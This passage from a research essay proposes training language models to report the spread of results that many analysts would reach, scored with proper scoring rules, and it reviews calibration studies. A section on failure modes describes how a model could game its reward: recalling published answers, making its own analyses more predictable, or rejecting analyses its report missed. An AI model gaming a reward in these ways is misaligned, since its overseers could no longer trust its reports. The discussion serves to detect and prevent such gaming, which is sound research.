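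In this experiment, the prompt included the distribution. A model reporting a range over analyses would have to work out the distribution from the data and the question, which is much harder.

#### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether a scoring rule can teach a model to judge its own uncertainty. Their model gave an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward was

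$$c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to report is $p$, and the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right.

Some proper scores fail in this formula. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward of 0. Range training avoids this problem if the reward is only the score for the distribution, with no separate bonus for a correct answer.

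Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Training on correctness alone left an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Adding the scoring rule reduced the gap to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (62.1% with the rule and 63.0% without it). On six sets of unfamiliar questions, the rule roughly halved the gap, from 0.46 to 0.21.

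Later work has varied the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to the reward, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces right-or-wrong labels with a target based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained models to list several answers with a confidence for each. On a medical task with several plausible diagnoses per patient, the resulting model found more of the correct diagnoses than one trained to give a single answer, but its top diagnosis was correct less often (43% compared with 55%).

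A list like this would suit a question such as how much trading volume grew, where some analysts measure dollars and others measure shares. But when several answers can be correct, Puri and colleagues' confidences are the chances that each answer is valid, and they need not add up to one. In a forecast of how many analysts will choose each option, the predicted fractions must add up to one.

#### Rewards for a whole distribution

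The closest match to range training is *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models to predict numbers, such as a program's running time or a molecule's solubility. For each question, the model made 12 predictions. The researchers scored the whole set with the CRPS and rewarded each prediction by how much worse the set would score without it.

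Suppose the true value is 5 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 8. The 8 is the worst prediction by squared error. Under the set-based reward, 8 and 4 each receive about 0.36, while 3 receives only 0.11. The 8 scores well because it is the only prediction above the true value, and the 3 scores poorly because it adds little to the 4.

After training with this reward, the models' 90% intervals missed their intended coverage by an average of 3 percentage points. The average miss was 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 after training with a reward based on squared error, which pushes all the predictions toward one value. Using squared error to score each prediction against a pooled estimate would probably have the same effect.

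Park and colleagues also rescaled the spread of every method's predictions after training, so the 3 points did not come from the reward alone. Their reward uses the ordinary CRPS. By Ferro's formula for bell curves, a set of 12 predictions gets the best score when its spread is only about 85% of the correct spread. To train a model to report the range, the trainer could use the fair version of the CRPS and replace the single true value with the ensemble's estimates.

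Reinforcement learning may not be necessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the correct label is known, a trainer can optimize the scoring rule directly and reach the same result with less noise. This would work for a model that outputs percentiles immediately, but not for one that first writes reasoning or runs code. Direct training also did worse in Park and colleagues' experiments on predicting running times. Adding a numerical output to the model and training it directly on the CRPS gave a rank correlation of 0.58 with the true times, compared with 0.66 for their method.

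#### Forecasts of empirical results

Researchers have also trained models to forecast measurements from real experiments. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to assign probabilities to eight ranges of possible speedup for a piece of code, and rewards it based on the measured speedup. A model could use the same format to report separate clusters of estimates.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test built from 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. A model gets up to 16 related experimental results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is supported. Half of the hypotheses are supported, so always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked hypotheses better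 than chance, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model with proper scoring rules, and the best version scored 0.177.

They also trained that version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. It stayed calibrated in the new area, but it could not tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones there. If range training generalizes in the same way, a model trained on economics might learn how much analysts usually disagree, but not which ecology questions divide ecologists. A trainer should therefore compare the model with a simple forecaster that centers its range on one standard analysis and always gives the same width on a common scale. If the model beat that forecaster in a new field, that would show it had learned something about the particular questions.

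Giving the model related examples may help. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to forecast the rest of a machine-learning training run from its first 20%. Including related runs in the prompt cut the forecasting error by 39% on loss curves, which track a model's prediction errors during training. A model with 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on public records, could also match the best large model on loss curves, though not on noisier ones. The paper's main comparison scored only the middle forecast, so it is better evidence that models can learn to predict results than that they can learn to give accurate ranges.

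#### Cheaper alternatives

A trained model also has to beat simpler ways of getting a range. One is to leave the model unchanged and widen its ranges by the factor that would have covered the right share of analyses on past questions. Conformal prediction is a formal version of this. *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes that such methods adjust a model's output without testing whether the model can produce good intervals itself, though that may not matter to a user. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a separate classifier that estimated the answering model's confidence did almost as well as the trained model, with a gap of 0.07 compared with the trained model's 0.03. Igoe and colleagues found that rescaling a model's probabilities after the fact came close to training on calibration, although it couldn't improve the ranking of hypotheses.

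Another alternative is to run a few real analyses. *OpenEstimate* (2025) compares models' estimates of real-world quantities with what a statistician could infer from a small sample, and a model's reported range can be compared with a few analyses in the same way. If a report is made of $n$ independent analyses, its expected divergence from the full distribution $G$ is $\int G(1-G)\,dy/n$, the same term that a small ensemble adds to the score. If the integral is 0.10 and the model's divergence, corrected for the size of the ensemble, is 0.02, the model's report is as accurate as one made of five analyses. Five agent analyses cost less than $30, so training is worthwhile only if the model is more accurate than five analyses or if many users need ranges quickly.

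### How well people forecast the spread

Human forecasts are another standard for comparison, and so far they have been poor. Alongside the brain imaging study, researchers traded in prediction markets where a contract's value depended on the share of teams that would report a significant result, so its price was a forecast of that share. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* reports that traders overestimated the chance of significant findings, even when they knew the dataset directly. The actual share of teams reporting a significant result averaged between 25% and 30% across the nine hypotheses.

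*Nonstandard Errors* reports that most teams in the finance study predicted too little variation across the teams' estimates, although the coordinators rewarded accurate predictions. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because the coordinators asked for a standard deviation, which extreme results can dominate. For market efficiency, the middle half of the estimates was as wide as it would be in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 5,817.5, or 20.6 after the coordinators capped extreme values. A team that judged the typical disagreement correctly would have answered about 5 and looked badly overconfident.

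Researchers' forecasts contain useful information about which findings will replicate, according to *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which combined surveys and prediction markets from four projects covering 103 published findings. But predicting whether a finding will hold up in new data is a different task from predicting how analysts will disagree about the same data. To compare experts with the model fairly, the experts should give 80% ranges for the same questions before anyone runs the ensemble, and both should be scored by the same rule.

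### How the training could fail

**The model could learn a bias that every analyst shares.** The CRPS depends only on the distances among the reported values and the estimates, so adding 0.10 to all of them leaves the score unchanged. Training against an ensemble therefore can't correct a shared bias. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, a model that perfectly predicted the six correctly specified analyses would have reported 0.14 to 0.16, although the true effect was 0.20.

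A trainer can test the range by giving the model and the analysts simulated data with a known effect, then counting separately how often the range contains the analysts' results and how often it contains the true effect. If an 80% range contains 80% of the analysts' results but contains the true effect only half the time, users shouldn't treat it as a range for the true effect. The trainer could also ask the model for two ranges, one for other analyses and one for the true effect, and score the second only on simulated data. But the model would learn about the biases the trainer thought to simulate, which may differ from those in real data.

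**A model could learn the habits of particular agents.** In Gao and Xiao's study, 34 of the 35 agents running on OpenAI models measured trading volume in shares, while 90 of the 150 running on Claude measured it in dollars. Suppose a model learns from the OpenAI agents to give a probability of 97% to the growth measured in shares (−4.6%) and 3% to the growth measured in dollars (6.1%). Scored against the Claude agents, its average CRPS would be about 6. A perfect report would score 2.6, and a report that gave each value a probability of 50% would score 2.7.

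Training on agents from one developer and testing on agents from another would detect habits like this, but not habits that all models share. Detecting shared habits requires human many-analysts studies, which are so rare that it makes sense to save them all for testing. The reanalyses of 100 published claims cover the most questions. Each claim has only about five analyses, too few to be informative alone, but the average over all the claims could be. The model should also see the original paper, as the reanalysts did. For verdicts, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* provides 38 analyses of the same hypotheses by 102 researchers.

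**The model could recall published results.** A model that has read about the soccer study could report a range around 1.31 without looking at the data. The reference agents might also remember the published answer, and the model would then score very well. Using unpublished data is the best protection. With a known dataset, the trainer can shuffle the skin-tone ratings among players to remove any real association, then ask again. If the reported range stays near 1.31 instead of moving toward 1, the model is relying on memory.

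Answers can also leak from training into testing when related questions are split between the two. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues kept machine-learning runs that shared part of their history on the same side of the split. For range training, all questions about the same survey or experiment should stay together, because analysts of one dataset face many of the same choices about how to clean the data and what to exclude.

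**The model could influence its own reference set.** If the model being trained also serves as an analyst, it can improve its score by making its analyses easier to predict. Even a perfect report gets a better average CRPS when the analysts agree more. Scoring with the divergence instead removes this direct reward for agreement, but similar analyses would still be easier to predict. A model that helps decide which analyses are valid could also improve its score by rejecting the ones its report missed.

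The trainer can prevent this by collecting the ensemble from other models before training starts and leaving it unchanged. The trainer can also run the model as an analyst before and after training and compare the spread of its results to see whether its own analyses have become more alike. A narrower spread could mean fewer errors, so reviewers would need to check which analyses had disappeared.

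### From a distribution to one number

Many users need a single number or a decision, and they can get it from a reported distribution once they specify a loss function, which states how bad each possible error would be. The best number is the mean if the loss grows with the square of the error, and the median if it grows in proportion to the size of the error.

Often one direction of error is worse than the other. Suppose each unit of underestimation costs $a$ and each unit of overestimation costs $b$. Raising the estimate slightly adds a cost of $b$ if the true value is below it and saves $a$ if the true value is above it. These balance when the probability of a value at or below the estimate is

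$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In the earlier example, five analyses found effects of 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. If we assume for now that the true effect is equally likely to be any of these, its mean is 0.26 and its median is 0.20. If underestimating the effect is three times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best estimate is the 75th percentile, which is 0.30. For someone who would adopt a program only if its effect exceeded 0.10, the chance of that is 80%.

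Readers cannot recover the spread of results from a pooled estimate alone. An estimate of 0.26 could come from these five results or from five analyses that all gave 0.26. The chance that the effect exceeds 0.10 is 80% in the first case and 100% in the second. A pooled estimate and a value for $\tau$ together describe the whole distribution if the results follow a bell curve, but they would not reveal clusters or long tails.

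A user also has to decide how the distribution over analyses relates to the truth. If the truth is like one more draw from that distribution, the user should take the spread of the analyses and add the sampling error they all share, which the spread leaves out. The model therefore needs to report a typical standard error as well. If the analyses scatter around the truth, the user should average them and rely mainly on the standard error of that average.

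If the analyses answer different questions, the user has to decide which question matters to them before choosing a number. For trading volume, averaging the two clusters gives growth of about 1.8% a year, which describes neither dollar volume nor share volume. A broker who earns a percentage of each trade's value needs the distribution for dollar volume, and one who charges per share needs the distribution for share volume.
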